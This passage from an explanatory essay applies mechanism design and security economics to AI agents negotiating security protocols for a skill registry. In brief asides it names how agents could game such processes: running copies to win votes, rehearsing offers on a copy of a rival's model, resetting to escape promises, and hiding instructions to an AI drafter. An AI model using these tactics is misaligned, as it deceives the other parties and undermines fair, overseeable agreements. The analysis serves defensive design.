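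*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) shows that a designer can steer this process too. The designer can choose from many natural-looking starting points besides pi, and also chooses the hash function, the order of the digits and what to do if the first result is unsuitable. Ten such choices with four reasonable options each give about a million different procedures. If one curve in a million has a weakness that only the designer knows about, the designer can search these procedures for one that produces such a curve, then publish only that one.

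A designer can privately try many plausible procedures for generating cryptographic constants, then publish the one that gives the result it wants. Researchers demonstrated this problem by using plausible procedures to produce constants that contained the string BADA55. A procedure is more convincing if the designer commits to it before knowing the result. In *Trap Me If You Can* (2015), Baignères and colleagues suggested taking the starting numbers from future lottery draws, so that a designer couldn't try many procedures in private unless it could also influence the lotteries.

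### Why standards take longer when money is involved

Researchers can show that a cipher is weak by attacking it, but they have no similar test to resolve disputes over who should profit from a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has to deal with such disputes when it writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can take part, and its working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. The chair judges whether a draft has broad support and whether the group has properly considered the objections.

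In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe investigated why the IETF became slower between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was changing from a largely academic network into a commercial one. He measured how long documents took from first draft to publication, and estimated companies' involvement from the email addresses of people who wrote to the working groups' mailing lists.

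Companies might have been more interested in difficult technical problems, which take longer anyway. To test this, Simcoe compared proposed standards with other IETF documents, which only provide information or describe experiments. Companies have less to gain or lose from those, because nobody has to build products around them. If technical difficulty alone explained the delays, both kinds of documents should have taken longer when more people from companies were involved.

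Simcoe compared proposed standards with informational documents and found that only the standards had slowed down. He concluded that conflicts over who would benefit had contributed to the slowdown. The comparison can't completely rule out other explanations, since a standard may need more technical work than an informational document on the same subject. Some of the extra time may also have produced better standards.

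Companies with conflicting interests may argue for longer in the IETF, where no participant can impose a result. In the CA/Browser Forum, a participant with that power can end the argument sooner, but the others then have to accept terms closer to what it wants.

### Who writes the rules for agents

People and companies still write the security standards for AI agents, and official bodies have mostly begun with general requirements. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. In early 2026, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers areas including agents' security and identity.

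Industry groups have published more specific advice. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, works on the AI supply chain and on secure designs for agents. In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, listed ten major risks for applications that use agents, including supply-chain attacks. Companies can ignore this advice without losing access to anything.

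The people who maintain agents' technical protocols have more direct influence. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to tools and data, to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new organisation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Individual maintainers review changes to the protocol, and the lead maintainers can veto those changes. But maintainers can't stop a company from running software that departs from the protocol.

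Registry operators and the makers of agent programs are in a position more like Apple's. ClawHub could refuse to list a skill without a permission manifest, and an agent program could refuse to run it. Publishers would then have to write manifests whether or not they had agreed to the rule. This power depends on control of the software, so it carries over easily from browsers to agents, and copying or resetting an agent doesn't weaken it. The power is weaker when users can switch registries or install skills from a local folder, as OpenClaw allows.

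Voting needs more protection when agents can be copied. The CA/Browser Forum gives each member organisation one vote, which its affiliates can't add to. It also requires members that issue certificates to operate a real certificate business, which is much harder to fake than an account on a discussion site. A vote among agents would need a similar rule of one vote per principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for), because otherwise a company could win by starting a thousand copies of its agent. Someone would also have to check that different accounts belong to different principals.

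Standards bodies already have some experience with changes of representative. Curt Spann endorsed the 2019 ballot for Apple and Clint Wilson endorsed the 2020 ballot, but Apple's position stayed the same. The members are organisations, and their votes remain on a public mailing list after their representatives leave. Agents that forget previous meetings could rely on a similar record if each new agent has to read it and its principal remains bound by what the previous agent accepted. Otherwise, a company could escape an unwelcome promise by resetting its agent.

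Letting rivals attack a proposal should work well for agents. A principal can run many copies of an agent at once and have each look for a different weakness in a draft. The copies may all miss the same fault, though, so it would help if competing principals used different models. Copying also creates a risk that human negotiators rarely face. A company with access to another agent's model could test thousands of offers on a copy, then make the one most likely to succeed in the real negotiation.

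Agents can write a new draft in seconds, but this may not shorten negotiations much. Simcoe's results suggest that conflicting interests cause delays even when writing isn't the problem. An agent can also repeat the same demand indefinitely with little effort, so the pressure to settle would have to come from the principals. Those most worried about the next attack would probably give way first.

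## Which ways of choosing a protocol limit self-serving proposals?

Apple could shorten certificate lifetimes without winning a vote because it controlled the software. Agents without that control need a procedure for choosing among drafts, and some procedures give them stronger incentives to exaggerate, trade votes or write terms for their own benefit. The procedures below don't use payments, except in one example where one agent pays another to review releases. Payments would make more procedures possible, but someone would have to provide the money.

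### Why almost any vote can reward lying

A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever gain by misreporting its preferences. Under the *revelation principle*, if a mechanism has an equilibrium that produces certain outcomes, another mechanism can produce the same outcomes by asking participants for their preferences directly, with honest reporting as an equilibrium. A designer therefore gains nothing by using a procedure that tolerates lies, such as several rounds of offers and bluffs.

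If each agent has worked out how much to exaggerate its preferences under one mechanism, a new mechanism can take the agents' true preferences and do the exaggerating for them, which leaves them no reason to lie. The new mechanism is strategyproof if each agent's original strategy was its best choice whatever the others did. Otherwise, honesty is best only on average, given what the agents believe about one another.

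By the revelation principle, a designer who wants to know whether any procedure can achieve a result only has to check those in which agents do best by reporting their true preferences. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, mention the objection that the principle assumes agents can work out their best strategies, however difficult the calculation. The agents must also trust whoever runs the procedure with their true preferences.

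The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* applies to voting rules that always pick exactly one winner from at least three alternatives, don't involve chance, and allow voters to have any preferences. Every such rule has at least one of three defects: a single voter always gets its favourite, some alternative can never win, or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences.

Suppose the five agents vote on whether to introduce manifests, outside review or a waiting period first, with alphabetical order breaking ties. Two vote for manifests and two for a waiting period. C likes review best and manifests least. If C votes honestly, manifests win the tie, so it gets a better result by voting for a waiting period, its second choice, which then wins.

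A case with two voters, A and B, shows why other rules have the same problem. Assume that a strategyproof rule adopts any option both agents rank first. Once A has reported its ranking, the outcomes B can still bring about through its own report are B's menu. An honest B must get its favourite from the menu, since otherwise it would gain by lying. If A ranks manifests first, they must be on the menu, because B might rank them first too.

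Now suppose the menu also contains review but not the waiting period. If B likes the waiting period best and review second, the rule picks review. But review may be A's last choice. In that case A can pretend to like the waiting period best, and the waiting period wins because both agents now rank it first. A gains by lying, so a strategyproof rule cannot produce this menu. The menu must contain either manifests alone, which means A decides, or all three options, which means B decides. A similar argument shows that the same agent must decide every time.

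The argument applies only when there are at least three options. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but whoever picks the two options has much of a proposer's power.

Replacing the ballot with a discussion doesn't help either. Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that among procedures that don't involve chance, only trivial ones can guarantee that every participant, whatever its preferences, has a strategy that is best no matter what the others do. This result applies even when participants do more than rank options.

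Manipulation can be unfair as well as wasteful because, as Conitzer and Walsh point out, it gives well-informed voters more influence than others. Among agents, this would probably favour principals who pay for stronger models. Some voting rules make it very hard to compute which lie would help a voter in a large election, but they offer little protection in a small one. With three drafts, an agent has only six rankings to try.

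### Taking the middle report

The theorem does not apply if agents' preferences follow a known pattern. The five agents want waiting periods of 0, 2, 3, 7 and 14 days. If the registry adopted the average, the waiting period would be 5.2 days. A, which wants 14 days, could raise it to 8.4 by claiming to want 30, or to exactly 14 by claiming 58. The others couldn't prevent this, because even if they all claimed 0, A could claim 70 and still get 14.

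The *median rule* adopts the middle report instead, which is 3 days. Now A gains nothing by claiming 30, because 3 is still in the middle. A and B can each change the result only by claiming less than 3 days, which would shorten the wait. D and E could only make the wait longer, and C already has the period it wants.

The rule works because the agents have *single-peaked* preferences. The options have a natural order, and each agent has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. An agent may still mind going a day over its favourite more than falling a day short.

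Not every agent will fit this pattern. Suppose E's principal runs its own week-long test on new releases. E most prefers no wait, but prefers 7 days to 3, because a 3-day wait delays the release without allowing the test to finish. If E honestly reports 0, the median is 3, so E does better by reporting 7, which raises the median to 7. Conitzer and Walsh note that declaring such preferences invalid would force voters like E to misreport.

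A strategyproof rule can also be biased. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, examined rules that ask each voter only for its favourite. He found that all the strategyproof ones that treat voters alike and never waste an improvement everyone would want are versions of the median rule. They differ in the fixed votes that the designer adds, known as phantom votes. With five agents, the designer adds four:

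| Phantom votes | Resulting waiting period |
|---|---|
| Two at 0 days and two at 30 | 3 days |
| One at 0 days and three at 30 | 7 days |
| Four at 30 days | 14 days |

No agent can gain by lying under any of these rules, but a designer who works for A would prefer the last one and could present the phantom votes as a safety margin.

Most protocols have several terms, and the agents could take the median proposal for each. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its analysis of strategy-proofness to several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that what an agent wants on one term doesn't depend on the others.

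Security terms often depend on each other. B may want a 7-day wait if nobody reviews releases, but only 1 day if two reviewers do. If B expects the group to approve two reviewers, it should report 1 day, which lowers the median from 3 days to 2. But if the group then rejects the reviewers, B has helped cut the wait to 2 days when it wanted 7. B's best report now depends on how the others vote, so the median rule is no longer strategyproof. Switching to another rule may not help. Even with slight links between terms, the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimous choices can be to let one agent decide everything.

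The median rule is also vulnerable to agents that copy themselves. If A adds two copies of itself, the reports become 0, 2, 3, 7, 14, 14 and 14, and the median rises to 7. If A adds four copies instead, the median rises to 14 days, which is what A wants. So the rule needs to allow only one vote per principal.

### Voting for a winner without helping oneself

The median rule can't decide who should write the protocol or audit releases, because the candidates have no natural order. Each agent may want the job for itself or its principal. *Impartial selection* means choosing a winner from among the voters so that no agent's vote affects its own chance of winning. If the Moltbook agents had chosen founding auditors this way, Rufio and eudaemon_0 could have voted, but their votes wouldn't have improved their own chances.

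*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) lets agents vote for as many others as they like and assumes that each agent cares only about whether it wins. This is a much narrower range of preferences than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows. Even so, a rule that doesn't use randomness can fail badly. Suppose A and B vote for each other, nobody else votes, and the rule picks A. If B withdraws its vote, B is the only agent with any support. But the rule can't let B's vote affect whether B wins, so it still can't pick B and has to choose an agent with no votes.

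Alon and colleagues therefore proposed a *partition mechanism*, which divides the agents at random. Fischer and Klimm (2013), in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, describe a simple version for choosing one winner:

1. Toss a coin for each agent to make it either a voter or a candidate.
2. Count only the votes that voters cast for candidates.
3. Pick the candidate with the most counted votes, and break ties at random. If there are no candidates, pick any agent at random.

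An agent in the voting group can't win unless everyone is in that group, in which case no votes count. Votes from agents in the candidate group never count. So no agent can improve its own chances by changing its vote.

For example, suppose A, C and D vote for B, while B and E vote for C. If the coins make A, D and E voters, B wins by two votes to one. But if both B and C become voters, the winner is usually an agent nobody voted for. Across all 32 possible results of the coin tosses, the winner has 1.9 votes on average, compared with B's 3, and about a quarter of the time the winner has none.

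The mechanism guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the agent with the most. That agent is a candidate half the time, and when it is, half of its votes count on average. The winner must then have at least as many counted votes, which gives half of a half, or a quarter. Fischer and Klimm show that the guarantee rises to three eighths if that agent has two or three votes.

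They also found a better rule, the permutation mechanism, which guarantees half of the top total. It goes through the agents in random order and keeps a provisional winner. Each new agent either replaces the provisional winner or drops out. *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) explains that the mechanism considers the votes an agent casts only after eliminating that agent, so those votes can't help the agent win.

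No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner's expected support will be more than half the highest support any agent receives. If two agents vote for each other, at least one of them has no more than a one-in-two chance of winning. If that agent withdraws its own vote, it becomes the only agent with any support, but its chance of winning can't change because the rule is impartial.

The permutation mechanism does better under some conditions. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proves that it guarantees two thirds if every agent casts exactly one vote. The 2014 paper shows that the guarantee approaches three quarters when the top agent has many votes. Choosing a panel of auditors instead of a single one can also raise the guarantee. Alon and colleagues divide the agents into more subsets as the panel grows, and the panel's guaranteed share of the best possible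 vote total approaches 100 percent.

Impartial selection removes the incentive to vote for oneself, but an agent may still care which of the others wins. If D's principal would get paid work under C's draft, D has a reason to support C even if B's draft is safer. Alon and colleagues' guarantee still holds if agents care first about being selected themselves and second about the agents they vote for winning. But the guarantee concerns how many votes the winner has, and those votes may reflect D's business interests.

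Agents can also trade votes. Agent A can't improve its own chance of winning, but it can improve agent B's, and B can return the favour. Alon and colleagues prove that no rule that resists such deals can do much better than picking a winner at random. With n agents, such a rule can guarantee at most 1/(n − 1) of the highest vote total, while a random pick guarantees 1/n. For five agents, that is 25 percent compared with 20 percent.

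Copies of one agent can vote for one another without negotiating. Suppose A's principal runs 20 copies, and each votes for all the others. About half the copies will be voters and half candidates. The other four agents can give one of their own at most three votes, so a copy of A will win almost every time. The rule still works as designed, because no copy has affected its own chance of winning.

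One vote per principal would stop this. It wouldn't stop agents with different principals from voting alike because they run on the same model.

### Drafting without knowing one's role

An agent has less reason to write a self-serving rule if it doesn't know which role it will have under that rule. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their position. Both ideas avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem by removing the differing interests that would lead people to vote against one another.

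Agents who choose without knowing which agent they will be can still arrive at different protocols. Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the best average result, while Rawls thought they would protect whoever ends up worst off. Suppose each day away from the preferred waiting period is equally bad for all five agents. Harsanyi's approach then leads to a 3-day wait, which is 3.8 days from an agent's ideal on average. Rawls's approach leads to a 7-day wait, which puts no agent more than 7 days from its ideal, whereas a 3-day wait leaves A 11 days from its own.

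This is only a thought experiment for people, but principals could try it with agents. They could start a new agent, show it the interests of all five principals without saying which one it works for, and ask it to write a protocol. The main weakness is that the principals still know who they are, so they can exaggerate their interests or reject a draft that doesn't favour them. The agent might also guess its role from the details, for instance if it knows that it works for a bank and only one description sounds like a bank.

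### Dividing the power to draft

One agent could write the terms and the other choose, as when one child cuts a cake and the other picks a slice. Suppose either A or B has to review releases, and the other pays the reviewer a fee. A sets the fee, then B chooses whether to review or pay. Reviewing would cost A 30 units and B 50.

If A knows nothing about B's costs, a fee of 15 is the safest choice, because A loses 15 whether it pays the fee or earns it for a review that costs 30. If A knows B's costs, it can set the fee at 24. B would then lose 26 by reviewing and 24 by paying, so it would pay. A would do the review and lose only 6.

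This method isn't strategyproof. Its main weakness is that a well-informed drafter can regain much of its advantage, and a company that can test offers on a copy of the other agent's model may be very well informed. The method also needs roles that the agents can swap. E gains little from choosing between waits of 13 and 14 days if A wrote both options.

In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits a complete draft, and an outside arbitrator must adopt one without changing it. Extreme drafts are more likely to lose, which gives both sides a reason to moderate their proposals. How much they moderate them depends on how well they can predict the arbitrator's choice.

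Suppose A wants as long a wait as possible, up to 14 days, and E wants none. The arbitrator picks the offer closer to the period it thinks is right. A and E think that period is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6 days, and each cares only about the average result. A's best offer is then 6 days and E's is 2. Each wins half the time, so the average wait is 4 days. If A asked for 7 days instead, it would win only 37.5 percent of the time, and the average would fall to about 3.9.

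If the arbitrator's view could be anywhere between 0 and 14 days, A and E's best offers would be their ideals of 14 and 0. An arbitrator therefore encourages more moderate offers by publishing clear standards in advance.

The main weakness of final-offer arbitration is that the arbitrator has to accept or reject a draft as a whole. A could combine a sensible waiting period with a clause that requires everyone to use its principal's auditor, and the arbitrator couldn't remove only that clause. The arbitrator could instead judge each clause separately, but the winning clauses might not fit together.

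Choosing a drafter at random gives every agent an equal chance of writing the protocol. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover rules that involve chance, but Gibbard later proved a version that does. Conitzer and Walsh explain that if preferences are unrestricted, a strategyproof rule that involves chance must be a lottery over simpler rules, in each of which either at most one voter affects the outcome or only two alternatives can win.

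Under another rule, the group draws one agent at random and adopts its draft. Each agent does best by proposing its ideal protocol, so the rule is strategyproof. Its main weakness is that nothing restrains the winner. A has a one-in-five chance of imposing a 14-day wait, or of making everyone pay its principal's auditor. In the waiting-period example, only A does better on average under this rule than under the median rule. Requiring a majority to approve the draft helps less than it might seem, since the proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's model needed a majority and still kept 60 of the 100 units.

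The group could instead draw two drafts at random and hold a majority vote between them. If the agents all submit their ideal waiting periods, A's 14 days loses to each of the others. A would do better to submit 5 days, which beats both 0 and 7. The vote is strategyproof, but the drafting isn't. Here, the incentive to misreport makes A's proposal more moderate.

### A neutral AI drafter

The agents could also ask an AI system that works for none of them to write the protocol. It could read a long statement from every member and quickly produce several versions. It would have no auditing business to promote unless its developer had one. Its main weakness is that members can't easily check whether it is neutral. The developer may also supply some members' agents, and models may favor terms written in the style of their own model family.

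Members can try to influence the drafter as well. Gibbard's broader result applies here, because members' statements to the drafter are part of a collective decision procedure. If the draft depends on how strongly members say they fear an attack, they have a reason to exaggerate. A malicious member could also hide instructions to the drafter in its statement.

Whoever sets up the drafter has a less visible advantage. They could privately try hundreds of prompts, then publish a neutral-sounding one that produces the draft they want. Designers of cryptographic constants can do much the same with the procedures for generating those constants. To prevent this, the group could fix the prompt and the exact version of the model before anyone submits a statement. It could also compare drafts from competing developers' models and look more closely at any clause that appears in only one draft. However,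 the models might all share the same bias, which this comparison would miss.

### Who chooses the choosing rule?

Agents may disagree about these methods for the same reasons they disagree about protocols. Agent A does better with a random drafter than with the ordinary median rule, while the other four do worse. If the agents vote on which method to use, they first need a rule for that vote, and they may disagree about that too.

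A demanding voting rule gives little protection if a smaller group can replace it. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) gives the example of California, which required two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds but let a simple majority change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55 percent, with only 53.4 percent in favour.

Barbera and Jackson study which voting rules would stay in place if each rule were used to vote on its own replacement. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes, s, that a proposal needs to replace the status quo. The rule is *self-stable* if there is no other threshold that at least s voters prefer to it. When voters choose the threshold, they don't know which proposals will come up, only how likely each voter is to support a change.

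If all voters are equally likely to support change, they all prefer majority rule, even if that likelihood is very low. However the vote splits, each voter is more likely to be in the larger group and therefore wants the larger group to win. This resembles Harsanyi's and Rawls's idea, in that voters can agree on a rule because they don't know which side they will be on.

The trouble starts when some voters are more likely than others to want change. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three voters support change with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 3/8 and the fifth with probability 3/16. If these voters are A to E in that order, A, B and C prefer a threshold of 2 votes, D prefers 3 and E prefers 4. None of the possible thresholds is self-stable:

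| Current threshold | Who would vote to change it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | All five | 2 votes |
| 2 votes | D and E | 3 votes |
| 3 votes | A, B and C | 2 votes |
| 4 votes | A, B, C and D | 3 votes |
| 5 votes | All five | 4 votes |

In each row, the agents that want a change have enough votes to make it under the current rule. The group could therefore switch between 2 and 3 indefinitely.

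A separate, stricter rule for changing the threshold can solve the problem. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if changing that rule requires unanimity, because at least one voter won't want a threshold higher than a majority and at least one won't want a lower one. In the example, A, B and C still want to lower the threshold from 3 to 2, but D and E can block them. Requiring two thirds for such changes isn't always enough. In another of their examples, 11 of 16 voters want a threshold below a majority, and they can adopt it because they make up just over two thirds.

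If changing a security protocol's voting rule requires unanimity, an attacker who takes over one member can block any change to it, even when all the other members want to fix a flaw. Barbera and Jackson assume a fixed group of voters, but agents may join or leave. A threshold below unanimity that was stable for five agents may not be stable for eight.

The five agents should settle how they will vote before anyone submits a draft. In the model, once voters know which side of a proposal they are on, they can no longer agree to any threshold change that would alter the result. But self-stability only explains why a rule lasts once a group has it, so the first rule has to come from somewhere else, such as the registry's operator or a contract that every principal signs.

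## Can every agent be given a reason to join?

An agent has no reason to join an agreement unless it expects to do better by joining than by staying out. Economists call this condition *voluntary participation*. It is hard to meet in security because an agent that stays out may still benefit from the precautions of those that join. Payments can help, since the agents that gain most can compensate those that would lose, but some agreements would still need money from outside the group.

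### Three ways to depend on other agents

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes three ways in which one participant's security can depend on the others' effort. In the *total effort* case, security depends on the sum of everyone's effort, as when several agents each read part of a long list of releases. In the *weakest link* case, it depends on the least careful member. For example, an attacker may need to steal only one member's publishing token to send a malicious update to all of them. In the *best shot* case, only the greatest single effort counts. Once one good reviewer has exposed a malicious release, a second reviewer adds nothing.

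With total effort, the agents can end up buying too little review. Suppose review costs 10 units a day. The first day removes half of the danger, and each later day removes half of what is left. A values complete protection at 52, so the first day is worth 26 to A, the second 13 and the third 6.5. A therefore buys two days. Nobody buys a third, because it would be worth only 6.5 to A, 4.75 to B and less to each of the others. But it would be worth 15 to the five agents together, which is more than it costs.

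Varian shows that, in general, the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others *free-ride*, meaning they benefit without contributing. The total amount of work is always too low, and the agent that does it may not be the one that could do it most cheaply.

In the weakest link case, no agent gains by being more careful than the least careful member, so the agents match one another, possibly at a very low level. They can be no more careful than the least interested agent would choose to be. Here that agent is E, whose owner would choose no effort at all. New members tend to make such a group less secure, because any of them may be less willing to make an effort than the current weakest member.

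It also matters who commits first. If A announces first that it will buy no review, B or C will buy one day. A then gets protection worth 26 for nothing, while buying two days itself would have left it with a gain of only 19. The group ends up with one day of review instead of two. In the total effort case, Varian therefore recommends that the agent with the least to gain relative to its costs move first. In the weakest link case, an early announcement does no harm, because the others will match a high level but never exceed a low one.

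### Protection that pays only if others have it

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses a choice that resembles the weakest link. Its main example is an airline that can screen the bags it checks in, but not the bags other airlines transfer to its planes. Similarly, an agent that carefully checks what it installs can still be harmed by something another agent let in.

Suppose each of two agents can buy a precaution for 15 units. An agent without it has a 0.2 probability of letting in an attack that harms itself and a 0.5 probability of letting in one that harms the other agent. The probability of harming the other agent can be higher because an attacker may use a careless agent only to reach a richer victim. The victim of an attack loses 100 units, and a second attack adds nothing to the loss. The precaution blocks every attack that would come in through its owner,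 but none that come in through the other agent.

| One agent's expected cost | Other agent invests | Other agent doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| It invests | 15 | 65 |
| It doesn't invest | 20 | 60 |

If the other agent invests, the precaution saves 20 and costs 15, so it is worth buying. If the other agent doesn't invest, the precaution saves only 10, because half the time the other agent would have caused the same loss anyway. In general, if p is the probability of an agent's own breach, q is the probability that a breach spreads from an unprotected agent, and L is the loss, the precaution saves pL when the other agent invests and pL(1 − q) when it doesn't.

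"Both invest" and "neither invests" are therefore equilibria, although the first costs each agent 15 and the second costs each 60. If the agents are stuck in the second, each needs only a credible assurance that the other will invest. If the precaution cost 25, an assurance wouldn't be enough. Both agents would still be better off if both invested, but each could save 5 by dropping out. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and an agreement would have to change the agents' incentives as well as their expectations.

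The gap between the two thresholds depends on contagion. If q were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the precaution would be worth 18 beside an unprotected agent, so an agent that could buy it for 15 would do so whatever the other did. It therefore matters how often one careless agent harms another, but there is little evidence on this for AI agents.

When one compromised agent can harm all the others, agents in larger groups have less reason to protect themselves. In a group of five, an agent with four unprotected neighbours has a 1 in 16 chance of escaping harm from them, which reduces the value of its own precaution from 20 to 1.25. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one computer in an unprotected network approaches zero as the network grows. The effect is weaker for airlines because a bomb can explode on only one plane. A malicious update is more like a computer virus because it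 can spread to every user.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, applies similar reasoning to AI agents. In its model, agents invest too little in prevention when harm can spread between them, and the shortfall grows with how far the harm can spread. Agents that share a foundation model also share its faults, and adding more of them doesn't reduce that risk. The paper is preliminary, its numbers are illustrative, and it leaves fitting its model to real deployments as an open problem.

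### Tipping the rest of the group

One agent's decision can sometimes move a group from the bad equilibrium to the good one, which Heal and Kunreuther (2003) call tipping in *You Only Die Once*. In their computer-network example, an infection costs its victim 1,000 and protection costs 85. Two ordinary computers each have a 0.1 probability of infecting themselves and the same probability of infecting the others. A third has a 0.5 probability of infecting the others.

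Protection would save the owner of an ordinary computer 100 if the other two computers couldn't infect it. While those two are unprotected, its chance of escaping infection from both is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so protection is worth only 45 and its owner doesn't buy it. Once the third computer has protection, the value rises to 90, and both other owners buy it.

The change can also spread one agent at a time. If protection cost the second computer's owner 95 instead of 85, that owner wouldn't buy it in response to the third computer's change alone. But the first owner would, and this would remove the last outside danger to the second computer. Protection would then be worth the full 100 to the second owner, who would buy it too.

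The best agents to persuade are often those whose carelessness does the most harm to others. Heal and Kunreuther prove that if each agent is equally likely to harm any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest into joining consists of the most harmful agents. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), they add that this group is also the cheapest to win over. The most harmful agents may not be the ones that care most about security. E's owner keeps nothing worth stealing on E's test machine, but if the machine stores the publishing token for a popular package, persuading E to be careful could help the group more than persuading A, which already wants strict rules.

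Tipping can't move an agent that wouldn't protect itself even if everyone else did, and E seems to be one. But attackers may change such an agent's decision, because they have more reason to target the holdouts once most agents are protected. That raises the holdouts' own risk, which Heal and Kunreuther expect to make tipping easier.

### How equal shares unravel

The review in the five-agent example is a joint purchase, so no agent can start the process by buying it alone. It costs 100 units a month and is worth 120 to the five agents together, a gain of 20. If members split the bill equally, the group still loses it:

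| Members | Share for each | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 20 | D, which values the review at 5, and E, which values it at 0 |
| A, B, C | 33.3 | C, which values it at 25 |
| A, B | 50 | B, which values it at 38 |
| A | 100 | A, which values it at 52 |

Each departure makes sense for the agent that leaves, but the remaining agents then have to pay more. In the table, agents that leave are assumed to lose the protection. If the registry instead removes malicious releases for everyone, agents have even more reason to leave. C, for example, would keep a benefit of 25 without paying anything, as long as A and B kept buying the review.

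Unequal shares could prevent the collapse. If A paid 45, B 33 and C 22, while D and E paid nothing, nobody would lose. None of the three payers would want to leave, because if any one of them left, the review would be worth less to the other four combined than its cost of 100, and they would cancel it.

Setting these shares requires knowing what the review is worth to each agent. If the bill depends on what the agents report, B has a reason to claim that the review is worth 25 to it instead of 38. Fixed equal shares don't solve this problem, because the agents still have to decide whether to buy the review at all, and supporters would overstate its value while opponents would understate it.

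### A tax on changing the decision

The *Clarke mechanism*, named after the economist Edward Clarke, adds a tax that makes honest reporting the best strategy. It belongs to the family of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms. The voting rules without payments mostly failed to make honesty the best strategy, but payments make this possible.

Each agent reports its net value, which is the value of the review minus the equal share of 20. The group buys the review if the reports add up to more than zero. An agent is *pivotal* if the others' reports alone would have led to the opposite decision. A pivotal agent pays a tax equal to the net loss that the changed decision imposes on the others.

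| Agent | Net value | Sum of the others' net values | Would the others buy the review? | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | −12 | No | 12 |
| B | 18 | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| C | 5 | 15 | Yes | 0 |
| D | −15 | 35 | Yes | 0 |
| E | −20 | 40 | Yes | 0 |

The net values add up to 20, so the group buys the review. Only A is pivotal. It pays its share of 20 and a tax of 12, which leaves it with a gain of 20.

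A can't lower its tax of 12 by understating its value, because the amount depends only on the other agents' reports. It can avoid the tax only by reporting a net value below 12, but then the group rejects the review and A loses its gain of 20. A can't benefit from exaggerating either. If its true net value were 8, reporting more than 12 would get the review approved, but A would pay 12 for a gain of 8 and lose 4. D could block the review by reporting a net value below −35, but it would then be pivotal and pay 35 to avoid a loss of 15.

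The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let v be an agent's true net value and S the sum of the others' reports. Apart from an amount the agent can't influence, it receives v + S if the group buys the review and 0 if it doesn't. So it wants the group to buy exactly when v + S is above zero, and an honest report produces that decision.

The group has to give A's tax of 12 units to someone whose reports and interests play no part in the decision. If it returned the money to A, the tax would no longer deter exaggeration. If it divided each tax equally among the other agents, B would receive 3 units, but B could get more by understating its net value. If B reported 4 instead of 18, the group would still buy the review, A's tax would rise to 26, and B would receive 6.5. An auditor owned by A's principal would be a particularly bad choice of recipient, since A would in effect get its tax back.

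Agents can also cheat together. If B reports 31 instead of 18, A is no longer pivotal and saves 12, while B loses nothing. A could pay B half the savings. Two agents with the same principal wouldn't need a side payment.

The bigger problem is that D and E still lose 15 and 20. The Clarke mechanism makes it best for them to report those losses honestly, but it doesn't compensate them. If they can leave, they will, and the equal share rises to 33.3. The remaining three still vote to buy the review, but C now loses 8.3. After C leaves, A and B stop buying the review because its combined value to them is 90, which is less than it costs. The group therefore breaks up almost as quickly with an honest vote as it did with equal cost-sharing.

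In another version of the mechanism, instead of an equal share, each agent pays only the part of the 100 that the other agents' values don't cover. A pays 32, B pays 18, C pays 5, and D and E pay nothing. Honesty is still optimal, and no agent loses. But the payments add up to 55, so someone outside the group has to provide the other 45 every month.

### Why no payment scheme always works

The five agents run into this trade-off because their values are private. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, show that security has a further problem that remains even if everyone knows everyone else's values. They prove that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee these three conditions in every security problem:

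- *Social optimality*: the agents choose the efforts that minimise the group's total cost, including expected losses.
- Voluntary participation: no agent would do better by leaving while the others stay.
- *Weak budget balance*: the payments collected at least cover the rewards paid out.

The difficulty comes from what happens after an agent leaves. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that the remaining members then choose what is best for themselves, and the leaver chooses what is best for itself. They call the result the *exit equilibrium*. An agent will pay no more for membership than the difference between how well off it is in the agreement and in the exit equilibrium.

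Suppose the price of the review falls from 100 to 50. If any one agent leaves, the review is still worth at least 68 to the other four, so they will keep buying it, and the agent that left gets the protection free. This is true of every agent, so none will voluntarily pay anything, and the group raises none of the 50. At a price of 100, by contrast, A, B and C each know that the review will end if they leave. A group may therefore find it harder to fund a cheap review than one it can barely afford.

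Naghizadeh and Liu's proof uses groups whose members choose how much effort to put in. In one group, a central member's effort protects everyone, while each other member's effort protects only itself and the central member. For example, the central member could be the publisher of a package that four other agents use. Suppose a unit of effort costs 10, and an agent protected by x units has an expected loss of 100e^(−x), so each unit removes about 63 percent of the remaining expected loss.

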